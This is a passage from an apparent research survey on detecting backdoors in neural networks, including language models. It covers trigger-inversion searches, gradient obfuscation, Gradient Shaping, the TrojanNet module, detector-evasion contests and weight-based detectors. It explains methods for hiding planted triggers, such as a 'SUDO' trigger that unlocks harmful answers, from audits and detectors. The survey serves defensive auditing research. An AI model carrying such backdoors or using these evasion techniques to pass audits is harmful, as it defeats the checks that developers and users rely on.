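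However, detectors sometimes catch unreliable backdoors. In the earlier question-answering round, detectors' performance fell only slightly, even though the weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the contest normally required more than 0.75. Those models were smaller and had a narrower task. The task, the detectors or chance could explain the difference.

### A string that works and the string that someone planted

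Finding a string that produces the suspect output is easier than finding the string the attacker chose. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested both. Its organizers planted many triggers in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, told contestants which outputs the triggers produced, and asked them to find the triggers. One score measured how often the submitted strings forced the right output, and the other measured how closely they matched the planted triggers.

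Contestants did much better on the first measure. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers. Sampling sentences that resembled the example triggers did about as well. Contestants also already knew the outputs, an advantage an auditor would lack.

This is partly because the planted trigger is rarely the only one that works. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), other words also set off each backdoor, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that fragments of a trigger can be enough. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the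 time.

This helps an auditor who only needs to know whether to reject a model, but blocking the trigger or finding out who has been using it requires the planted string.

CSO-LLM recovers planted triggers in a restricted setting, where the language model classifies text by answering with one of a few fixed words. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a model that judges film reviews, so that it labelled negative reviews containing the trigger as positive. A simple search for words that make the answer "positive" more likely ranked "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th, because many words make a review sound more positive even without a backdoor.

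*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends blacklisting such words. But the model also rated "seriously" on its own as almost certainly positive, so a strict blacklist would probably remove part of the trigger. CSO-LLM instead ranks each candidate z by

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M is low when z pushes other reviews towards the target class. C is high when z changes the model's internal activations in the same direction as genuinely positive content does, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. "Effective" has an M of 0.241 and a C of 0.327, while "seriously" has an M of 0.798 and a C of 0.100. With λ at 50, the total M + λC is about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously". Lower totals rank higher, so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th.

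Li and colleagues tested two fixed triggers, this phrase and the rare token "mb", on four models with up to 4 billion parameters. On the largest model, which sorted questions into seven topics, the method detected 9 or 10 of every 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. It recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted phrases, while an older search, DBS, recovered one. The full search took about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes but couldn't identify the trigger.

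They also tested adaptive triggers made of the positive words that the penalty discourages. The method still caught most or all of the models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". That backdoor was less well hidden, since other positive words set it off a median of 42 per cent of the time. A filter that looks for out-of-place words in incoming text also removed the trigger. An auditor who had only the model and this search would still have passed all ten models.

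### Using the model to propose its own trigger

A model that has learned a backdoor contains information about the trigger, but asking the model for it directly doesn't work. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who also developed BAIT, trained models to name their own triggers. The model proposes a trigger, software adds it to ten prompts, and the model receives a reward based on how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is higher for short triggers, but only if they work.

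One model answered harmful requests after the word "SUDO". An early guess at this trigger was "fake weight loss drug", which earned a reward of 0.09. Later the model proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which earned 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which earned 0.975. The reward rose suddenly for four of the five backdoors tested.

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers included single words, short phrases, a sequence of four fragments and a repeated character, and the behaviours ranged from insecure code to gibberish. Shen and colleagues scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger. The average score was at most 0.008 before this training and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The model that wrote insecure code also found many phrases that worked as triggers, though nobody had planted them.

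All five backdoors came from earlier research, so none was designed to resist this method. The method also requires knowledge and data that an outside auditor usually lacks. The auditor must know what kind of bad behaviour to reward, and the preparatory training uses the original poisoned data with questions and answers reversed. A developer worried about its own data could meet these requirements, but a buyer with only the finished model could not.

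In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model with 70 billion parameters to propose triggers for BERT, a much smaller text classifier. The method handled triggers made of rare words or sentences, as well as a biblical writing style and a grammatical pattern. Retraining on the proposed triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93 to 14 per cent. The method also needs the poisoned training data, and they did not test it against an adaptive attack.

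Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits the fact that language models tend to memorize training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, then looks for fragments that recur in the results, since these may include the trigger.

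The scanner tests each fragment for three signs of a backdoor: the model's answers become more predictable, they differ from its usual answers, and the model makes little use of the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, all with fixed triggers. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one of the code models, the recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

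BAIT detected 43, 92 and 77 per cent of these models in three families, while the scanner detected 67, 100 and 83 per cent. BAIT often chose a harmless sentence with a higher Q-score than the planted one, so it needed another language model to identify suspicious text. These results are a useful check on BAIT's near-perfect scores, although they come from the developers of a rival method.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner. Their study also does not cover triggers that vary with context. The final check has to measure the right behaviour too. They used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and both might miss an unexpected kind of harm.

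*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a trigger with no fixed wording. The backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

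This test used one model and a simpler sampling procedure than Microsoft's, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. The paper's own method, which scores the texts for signs of hidden behaviour, ranked the question second of the 512. The number 13427 ranked first, and a piece of arithmetic ranked third. An auditor would have had to work out which of the three mattered, and then guess that the trigger was an attitude and not a topic.

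## Gradients that hide a trigger from the search

Most trigger searches follow gradients, so they work only if the gradient at the current input points at least roughly towards a trigger. A model can keep its backdoor and still pass the audit if its gradients don't lead the search towards the trigger. A designer can build in this property, called gradient obfuscation, or it can arise by accident.

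Researchers first encountered this problem while studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers find these images with much the same calculations that auditors use to find triggers. By 2018, several groups had published defences that seemed to withstand this search.

### Defences that only broke the search

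Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine of these defences, all from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Images that fooled these classifiers still existed, but the standard search couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven completely, and the seventh partly, with repaired searches. Four of the defended classifiers ended up with zero accuracy.

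They found three ways gradients fail. One, called shattered gradients, comes from a step with no useful slope. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. The fix is to run the model with the rounding in place but calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the search but accurate enough over many steps.

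Stochastic gradients come from randomness, such as a random crop before each classification. The gradient for one crop is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many crops. Vanishing gradients come from long chains of calculation. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, only about one part in 10¹⁵ reaches the input. To avoid this, the attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient can bypass the chain.

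Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search has failed because of its gradients:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Random sampling finds fooling images that the gradient search missed | Following a good gradient should beat luck |
| A search without access to gradients does better than one with access | The second search has more information |
| One large step does better than many small ones | The longer search has probably become stuck |
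| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | All the smaller changes are still allowed |
| Some images resist even unlimited changes | With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture |

An auditor can adapt most of these checks to a trigger search. For example, if Neural Cleanse can't find a trigger for some class even when its mask is allowed to cover the entire image, the search is faulty, because a photograph of that class would have worked.

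But a backdoor can pass all five checks. A defence against adversarial examples has to disrupt the search around every image, so it damages gradients widely. A backdoor's designer has to disrupt the search only around one trigger and can leave the other gradients intact. Athalye and colleagues also had good reason to expect that fooling images existed, so a failed search was suspicious. An auditor has no such reason for suspicion, because a search for a planted trigger should also fail on a clean model.

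Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack refutes a defence. An auditor who wants to clear a model has the same burden of proof.

An auditor can at least look for a shattered gradient in the model's code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor whose trigger must pass a check that has no usable gradient. A search like GCG never produced a valid trigger.

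### Why ordinary triggers are easy to find

A backdoor can also mislead a search when every gradient is correct. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) first asked why trigger inversion had done so well, winning nine of 11 TrojAI rounds by their count. They attributed this to a weakness in the backdoors. Networks learn simple triggers so thoroughly that the backdoor also responds to many distorted versions of the trigger, which gives the search a wide target.

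They measure the width of this target by the trigger effective radius. For an image x′ that carries the trigger, it is

r(x′) = the smallest ‖ε‖ for which the network's answer to x′ + ε differs from its answer to x′

where ε may alter only the pixels that the trigger covers. Averaging over many images gives the radius for the model. A trigger with a large radius works even when its colours are well off, and one with a small radius has to be almost exact.

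Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean and ten backdoored models for each attack. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect (r² = 0.60 between radius and AUROC). This correlation is weak evidence that the radius itself matters, because there were only ten attacks and they also differed in many other ways.

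A better test is to narrow the target while keeping the same trigger. Gradient Shaping does this, and the attacker needs only to contribute part of the training data. These are the AUROC scores of four trigger searches on CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets patch:

| Search method | Ordinary backdoor | Narrowed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| K-Arm | 0.85 | 0.60 |
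| Pixel | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other attacks and two other image collections. The score fell in all 84 comparisons, though sometimes by only two or three points. Neural Cleanse never scored above 0.65 on a narrowed backdoor. Pixel, which adjusts pixels directly instead of using a separate mask, did better, scoring up to 0.84. Zhu and colleagues describe all four methods as defeated, which is fair for Neural Cleanse but overstated for Pixel.

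The triggers that the searches returned overlapped the planted ones by less than 20 per cent and worked almost as well on a clean model, so the searches had apparently found natural triggers instead. Retraining a model to ignore the trigger that TABOR recovered cut an ordinary patch backdoor's success rate by 97.5 percentage points, but cut the narrowed backdoor's by only 1.5.

The narrowed backdoors generally still worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They also survived brightening and JPEG compression about as well as ordinary backdoors. When Zhu and colleagues brightened the images slightly, the narrowed backdoor worked 90.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 91.2 per cent. A trigger that has to be almost exact can probably survive these changes because the radius measures the most damaging change of a given size, and brightening or compression is rarely the most damaging.

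Reese and colleagues include the study among TrojAI's results. They write, in line with the study's abstract, that Gradient Shaping makes the model's output change more slowly near the trigger. But in the study's analysis and experiments, the output changes faster, which makes the trigger hard to find.

### Hitting a narrow target

An example shows how quickly a target can shrink. Suppose the trigger is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels with three colour values each, or 75 numbers in total, and the backdoor works whenever every number falls within a certain band around its correct value.

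If each band spans 0.9 of the possible range, a random patch works with probability 0.9⁷⁵, or about 1 in 2,700. If each band spans only half the range, the probability falls to 0.5⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. An auditor trying a million random patches a second would need, on average, more than a billion years to find one that works, even though each colour can be off by a quarter of the range in either direction.

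A gradient search does far better than this because it can start outside the working region. Just outside, the network usually gives the target class slightly more probability than it does further away. The gradient shows how changing each of the 75 numbers would affect that probability, so the search can improve all of them a little at every step instead of having to guess them all correctly at once. Its chance of success depends on the size of the catchment area, which is the set of starting points from which following the gradient leads to the trigger. For an ordinary backdoor, the catchment area can be vastly larger than the working region.

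Narrowing the trigger shrinks the region of inputs from which gradients lead to it. Outside that region, the network responds to a near miss as it does to any other patch, and the search follows whatever slope it finds, perhaps to a natural trigger. A search that does reach the right region may then step over the trigger. Suppose the loss there is a V-shaped valley with a depth of 1 and a distance w from the rim to the bottom. Its walls have a slope of 1/w, so a gradient step with step size ε moves the search by ε/w. To stay in the valley, the search needs ε/w to be smaller than about w, so ε must be smaller than about w². A valley one tenth as wide requires a step size one hundredth as large, and with such a small step size the search hardly moves on the gentle slopes outside the valley.

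Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the first point for a function of one variable made of straight segments. They show that a search from a random start is more likely to end in the valley around the best point when that valley is wider. They assume that the search never leaves this valley after entering it, so the proof doesn't cover overshooting. A second theorem, for many variables, shows that the search converges faster when the function is less steep near its best point. That theorem applies only to functions without false valleys, a condition that trained networks are unlikely to meet. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proofs.

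An evader can't narrow the trigger without limit. If the trigger tolerates less noise than ordinary images do, a user can disable it without changing the model's other answers by adding a little noise to every input. Zhu and colleagues found that the trigger of a BadNets model can be narrowed a lot before it reaches this limit, because it starts out tolerating far more noise than the network's ordinary classifications do.

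### A module that gradients barely reach

TrojanNet hides its trigger by keeping the backdoor out of the main network. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) attached a separate 32-neuron network to a finished classifier. The added network takes one patch of 4 by 4 pixels as input. If the patch contains one of 4,368 black-and-white patterns, the added network overrides the classifier's answer, and otherwise it outputs zeros. When each of the 1,000 classes in an ImageNet classifier was given its own trigger, every trigger worked and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

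They describe such a model by the equation

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x))

Here f is the ordinary classifier, g is the malicious answer and h is a switch that is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The malicious part contributes two terms to the gradient:

(∂g/∂x) · h(x) + (∂h/∂x) · g(x)

On a clean image h is almost zero, so the first term nearly disappears. The second term depends on how sharply the switch responds to small changes in the image. Tang and colleagues trained the module to output almost zero on random image patches and on patterns that resemble the triggers, which also made its slope there very small. The module's neurons use the sigmoid function, whose slope at an output of s is s(1 − s). At an output of 0.0001 the slope is about 0.0001, compared with a maximum of 0.25. This vanishing gradient gives the search almost no evidence that the module exists.

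In a test on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse gave TrojanNet models about the same anomaly index as clean ones, while models infected by two older attacks scored above the threshold of 2. The gradients may not be the only reason, because TrojanNet had infected every class, and that alone can defeat the outlier test. But Tang and colleagues found that the trigger recovered for an infected class was as large as one for a clean class, which suggests that the search itself had failed.

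The module is much easier to find by inspecting the network's parts because, like the fooling circuit, it adds a path from the input to the last layer that no published design contains. Tang and colleagues also ran activation maximization on one of the module's neurons, with a penalty on the pattern's size, and the resulting image showed where on the picture the trigger belonged. They call this result preliminary. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, treats trigger searches as a complement to inspecting that structure.

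### More starts, smaller steps and no gradients

The simplest response to a missed trigger is to search again from other starting points. In the patch example, if the catchment area covers 1 in 2,700 starting points, 10,000 random starts have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one inside it. This is possible but takes a lot of compute, because each start requires a full search for every class. If the catchment area is as small as the second working region, no number of restarts will help.

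Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the narrowed patch backdoor with steps as small as 0.0001 (the usual range is 0.001 to 0.005), which should prevent overshooting. They also tried three ways of turning gradients into steps, one of which takes the curvature of the loss into account. Even with the smallest steps, the AUROC stayed at about 0.55, which suggests that the search rarely got close enough to the trigger for overshooting to matter.

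An auditor can also search for triggers without gradients. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated annealing, which makes a small random change to a candidate trigger and keeps the change if it improves the trigger. To avoid getting stuck, the search also accepts many changes that make the trigger worse early on, then fewer as it continues. The method needs only the model's outputs.

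The raw attack success rate is a poor guide for this search, because most small improvements don't change the class of any image. The method therefore scores each image by

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

and averages the results. Here δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score rises as δ passes zero. With λ at 10, a change that moves δ from −0.5 to −0.4 leaves the success rate at zero but raises the score from 0.007 to 0.018.

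Popovic and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge and on models they trained themselves. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in every group except one group of digit classifiers with patch triggers, where its AUROC was 0.90 because some patches were large enough to change the digit. Its AUROC was also 1.00 on two subtler attacks, WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and LIRA, which adds faint noise tailored to each image. AEVA, an earlier search without gradients, did little better than guessing on WaNet.

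These scores depend partly on knowing what kind of trigger to look for. For WaNet, the method searched over the kind of warps specified in the attack's published description. Such knowledge can help an auditor more than gradients do. An auditor who guessed that TrojanNet's triggers were 4-by-4 patterns of black and white pixels would have only 65,536 patterns to consider. An ImageNet picture 299 pixels square has 87,616 places to put one. If the model had 1,000 working triggers, random guessing would find one about once in 5.7 million tries, which an ordinary computer could easily run.

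A search without gradients can work when gradients are shattered or vanishing, but it still needs the score to rise as a candidate approaches the trigger, and a narrow trigger provides little of that rise. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove one of their narrowed backdoors with GangSweep, which they classify as a method not based on gradients. Afterwards the backdoor still worked 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 59 to 65 per cent for the ordinary version.

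### Smoothing the model before searching it

Another remedy is to widen the target again. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, introduced a method called SmoothInv that searches a blurred version of the model. It adds random noise δᵢ to N copies of the image, usually 40, and averages the model's answers:

G(x) = (1/N) · Σ F(x + δᵢ)

The search then follows the gradient of G instead of F, starting from a single clean photograph and keeping the total change small. One version also uses an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before the model classifies it.

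Sun and Kolter tried this on four backdoored classifiers, including one with a nine-pixel trigger and one with a single-pixel trigger. Without the clean-up step, the recovered triggers worked 88 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. Triggers from the same search without smoothing worked 36 to 85 per cent of the time, and those from Neural Cleanse worked at most 16 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only one image to work with. The searches were also given the target class. In a separate check, SmoothInv identified that class in all four models, but four models are too few to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm.

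The paper includes two adaptive attacks. The first used a patch of random noise as its trigger. SmoothInv's clean-up step erased the patch, so the version with that step could not have found it. The simpler version still recovered triggers that worked 65 or 91 per cent of the time, depending on how large a change it allowed.

The second attack trained the nine-pixel backdoor to stop working under noise. This lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.3 to 92.6 per cent on ordinary images and from 94.9 to 59.6 per cent on the smoothed model. SmoothInv still recovered triggers that worked 89 per cent of the time. The same training reduced the single-pixel backdoor's success rate on ordinary images more sharply, from 79.7 to 45.8 per cent.

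This second attack is the closest of Sun and Kolter's tests to a narrowed trigger, but its backdoor was still fairly tolerant, since it survived the noise more than half the time. They did not test Gradient Shaping, and smoothing could fail against a much narrower trigger. If a trigger requires one brightness value to be within 0.01 of the right level, and the auditor adds noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, about a tenth of the noisy copies will activate it even when the starting value is off by 0.05. This gives the search a faint signal from further away. If 75 values all have to be right at once, only 10⁻⁷⁵ of the copies will activate the trigger, and the backdoor will have almost no effect on the average. The noise also has to be mild enough for the trigger to survive, and an auditor can only guess how mild that is. Sun and Kolter tried four noise levels for each model.

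SmoothInv also works only on patch triggers. Sun and Kolter report that it does not recover warps or colour filters.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Image classifiers, like language models, can respond to triggers that nobody planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoored network maps many image patterns to the same region of its internal activations, so patterns other than the planted trigger can set off the backdoor. In their experiments, one defence cut the original trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 models to between 8 and 21 per cent, but newly found triggers still worked 74 to 87 per cent of the time. They conclude that backdoors are easier to detect than people had assumed, because finding any one of these triggers is enough.

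The experiments do not fully support that conclusion, because clean networks have working triggers too. To confirm that a new trigger used the backdoor, Abad and colleagues compared its effect inside the network with that of the original trigger, but an auditor would not have the original. Their argument also assumes that the trigger tolerates some noise, and Gradient Shaping reduces this tolerance.

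They also found that an undirected search can mislead. When they altered images just enough to cause any error, the backdoor's target class was among the least common wrong answers. For one WaNet model, it accounted for about 1 per cent of the errors, although a search aimed at that class succeeded on every image. An auditor who only looked for a class that attracts errors would have cleared this model.

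Trigger searches have also failed in recent tests for reasons unrelated to obfuscated gradients. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that when a backdoor uses features of the class it attacks, an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead of the trigger. *GARD* (2026) examines InverTune, a defence for models that match images with text. InverTune first uses a small patch to identify the backdoor's target. When the attacker's trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, the backdoor made the model label images "banana" 94 per cent of the time, but InverTune identified the target as "screen". This error caused most of the defence's failure, which suggests that an auditor should try other shapes of trigger before blaming the gradients.

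## Backdoors trained to pass detectors, and the detectors built in reply

Narrowing a trigger or flattening a module's gradients requires some understanding of why the search works. A designer can also train the backdoored model against the detector until the detector gives it a lower suspicion score. In 2022 the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, offered prizes for backdoors that evade detectors and for detectors that catch such backdoors. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 70 teams submitted entries.

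### A contest with prizes for both sides

The organizers trained 8,000 image classifiers on four collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and German traffic signs. The triggers were small patches or faint patterns blended over the whole image. To make these backdoors harder to detect than usual, the organizers started from clean networks, penalized changes that made a network look unlike a clean one, and trained each network to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, so that fewer patterns would activate the backdoor.

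In three of the tracks, contestants had to work out which networks had backdoors, what each backdoor's target class was, and where on the image its trigger went. In the evasive track, they built the backdoors themselves. Each team submitted 200 digit classifiers with prescribed triggers and target classes. Each backdoor had to work more than 97 per cent of the time, so that teams could not make it harder to detect by weakening it.

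The organizers compared the entries with three published detectors: Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. ABS (artificial brain stimulation) looks for neurons that react abnormally when stimulated, then searches for a trigger. MNTD (meta neural trojan detection) feeds the same inputs to many clean and backdoored networks and trains a small classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. It too relies on input optimization, because it adjusts the inputs to make the groups easier to distinguish, but these inputs need not resemble any trigger.

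### Evasive backdoors beat the existing detectors

An entry's score in the evasive track was the highest AUROC that any of three detectors achieved on it. The detectors were MNTD and two simpler ones, one based on a network's accuracy and the other on how well it ignored incorrect triggers. Standard backdoors scored 0.941 and the organizers' own evasive ones 0.739. The three best entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

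These scores make the backdoors look slightly better hidden than they were. Contestants gained by pushing the AUROC of the two simpler detectors below 0.5, but a detector that is reliably wrong is still informative. Suppose a detector flags networks with low accuracy, and a team makes its backdoored networks unusually accurate. The AUROC might fall to 0.2, but an auditor who noticed the pattern could reverse the detector's scores and get 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the winning entries still beat the organizers' own backdoors after allowing for it.

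The result for MNTD doesn't have this problem, since its performance fell to chance. It is also more surprising, because the organizers retrained MNTD on labelled examples from each team's submitted networks, and it still could not detect other backdoors made by the same team.

### New detectors beat the evasive backdoors

For the final round, the organizers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors, using the method of team NJUST, which had come second in the evasive track. Contestants then had to detect these backdoors. The table compares the best entry with the best of the three published detectors in each task.

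| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best published detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoors, first round | AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect evasive backdoors, final round | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.603 |

In the final round, ABS scored 0.490, MNTD 0.498 and Neural Cleanse 0.603. Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 and a third scored 0.997. One of the two top-scoring teams had also built the best evasive backdoors. The final round did not include that team's backdoors, so it did not test whether the new detectors would have caught them.

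The Exness team won the first detection round by calculating simple statistics for the weights in each layer of a network and training a simple model to predict from them whether the network had a backdoor. IUB, which had the other perfect score in the final round, fed the weights directly into a classifier designed for sequences of measurements. Mazeika and colleagues found these results surprising, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and concluded that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

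The winners trained on labelled networks made by the same method. This was a great advantage, but it can't fully explain their success, because MNTD also had labelled examples in the evasive track and failed. The backdoors apparently left a clear trace in the weights but little in the outputs that MNTD examined.

Detecting a backdoor proved much easier than finding its trigger. In the trigger-synthesis track, contestants had to mark the rectangle that the trigger covered, but did not have to reproduce its colours. Their score was the area shared by the marked and true rectangles, divided by the total area the two covered. For example, a contestant who marked 100 pixels, 44 of them within a 100-pixel trigger, would score 44/156, or about 28 per cent. The best team averaged roughly that, while the second scored 28.1 per cent and the third only 11.1.

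A search that finds a working trigger can still score low if the network responds to several, but Mazeika and colleagues had trained these networks to ignore incorrect triggers. All three leading teams in this track used some form of trigger inversion, so they still relied on input search to find the triggers. An auditor with only a weight classifier could say that a network was probably backdoored but could not show the developer a trigger that proved it.

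### An adversary who keeps retraining

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues that an adversary who knows the detector and can keep retraining the model will evade detection, even if the detector is retrained too. This seems to contradict the result of the final round.

They consider detectors like MNTD, which judge a model by its outputs. Let z_T be a backdoored model's output for a random input and z_C a clean model's output. The detector h gives the probability that an output came from a clean model. The two sides play a game with the value

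E[log(1 − h(z_T))] + E[log h(z_C)] + L_trigger + L_clean

E denotes an average. The detector is trained to make the value large by giving backdoored models a low h and clean models a high one. The adversary tries to make it small by producing outputs that get a high h. The last two terms are the model's errors on triggered and ordinary inputs, so the adversary also has to keep the backdoor working and the model accurate.

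For fixed models, the best possible detector is

h(z) = q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z))

where q_C(z) and q_T(z) measure how often clean and backdoored models produce the output z. If an output is three times as common among clean models, h is 0.75. If the two sets of outputs have the same distribution, h is always 0.5 and the detector is guessing. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that the game's optimal solution has this property.

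The experiments ran for 20 rounds on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands. Before the first round, MNTD detected the backdoors with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. When the adversary made the last move, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.04. Retraining the detector once more raised them to between 0.62 and 0.88 on images, and on speech to 0.28 for one type of trigger and 0.75 for the other.

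These figures do not show the outcome the proof describes. If the outputs of clean and backdoored models had become identical, the AUROC would have been about 0.5 whoever moved last. A score of 0 means the detector ranked every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one, so the outputs still differed completely. The adversary had learned to fool one version of the detector, and retraining the detector recovered much of the lost accuracy. Who moves last therefore matters a great deal. A developer who can resubmit a model after every failed audit moves last, but once the developer has released the weights, an auditor can return to them with a better detector.

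The evasion also lowered accuracy on harder tasks. Accuracy fell from about 83 to 75 per cent on spoken commands, but hardly changed on digits. Sahabandu and colleagues also report evading Neural Cleanse and TABOR, but for those tests they switched to a backdoor that moves each class to the next one rather than all classes to a single target. Neural Cleanse looks for one unusually small trigger, so this change alone could explain much of its failure.

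*Game of Trojans* and the final round can both be right because they concern different evidence. The proof in *Game of Trojans* covers a model's outputs on random inputs. A backdoored model can match a clean one on all of those inputs and still misbehave on a trigger that random inputs almost never contain. But the backdoor has to be somewhere in the model's weights, and the proof doesn't cover detectors that inspect the weights or searches that find the trigger.

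This does not make weights safe from the same strategy. Clean networks differ from one another too, so an adversary only has to make the weights look like those of some clean network. Entrants in the evasive track did not have to beat the detectors that won the final round. Another round requiring this would have tested weight analysis better.

### How many examples a weight classifier needs

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested how simple a weight detector can be. The detector treats each weight as a separate feature, keeps the 1,000 that best distinguish clean from backdoored example networks, and scores a network by a linear combination of them. If the networks all started from the same public model, the method first subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what later training changed.

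Networks trained from scratch are hard to compare because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can behave identically even though the neuron that detects wheels is the fifth in one and the ninetieth in the other, so comparing their weights position by position is meaningless. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights in each layer from smallest to largest, which discards their positions but makes the lists comparable. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on the 2022 challenge's digit classifiers, from 0.44 to 0.90 on the traffic sign classifiers, and from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, detection was perfect even without sorting.

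The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks with the same architecture. An auditor can train 50 digit classifiers in an afternoon, but not 50 large language models. If the developer started from a public model, the auditor could fine-tune copies of it, some with backdoors, using far less computation. Training adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that modify a model, takes even less. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector for backdoored adapters, but it needs a new set of labelled adapters for each family of models. An auditor examining a large model that a company trained from scratch has no practical way to obtain such examples.

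An auditor who can make example models still has to guess what kind of backdoor the developer used. A wrong guess sometimes does little harm. Huster and colleagues trained their classifier on small networks with a checkerboard trigger and tested it on networks with a watermark trigger, then did the reverse. With sorting, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But in TrojAI's object detection round of February 2023, the hidden models differed from the examples in several ways, including their triggers, and the method scored only 0.52, compared with 0.89 to 1.00 on five other rounds. The only entry in the February round to exceed 0.8 used trigger inversion.

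No one has a good account of what these classifiers detect, so an auditor can't tell in advance which models they will fail on. In one TrojAI round, Huster and colleagues found that average weight size was useless for telling clean and backdoored models apart, even though one might expect a backdoor to need larger weights to produce a strong reaction to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier given the size of each layer's weights was right 64 per cent of the time, so the sizes contained some information, but the difference was not simply that backdoored models have larger weights.

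### Larger models leave more room to hide

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. In one comparison using the same dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large models. Adding a backdoor to a small network that needs all its weights for its main task requires noticeable changes to some of them, while in a large network the change can be spread in small amounts across many weights.

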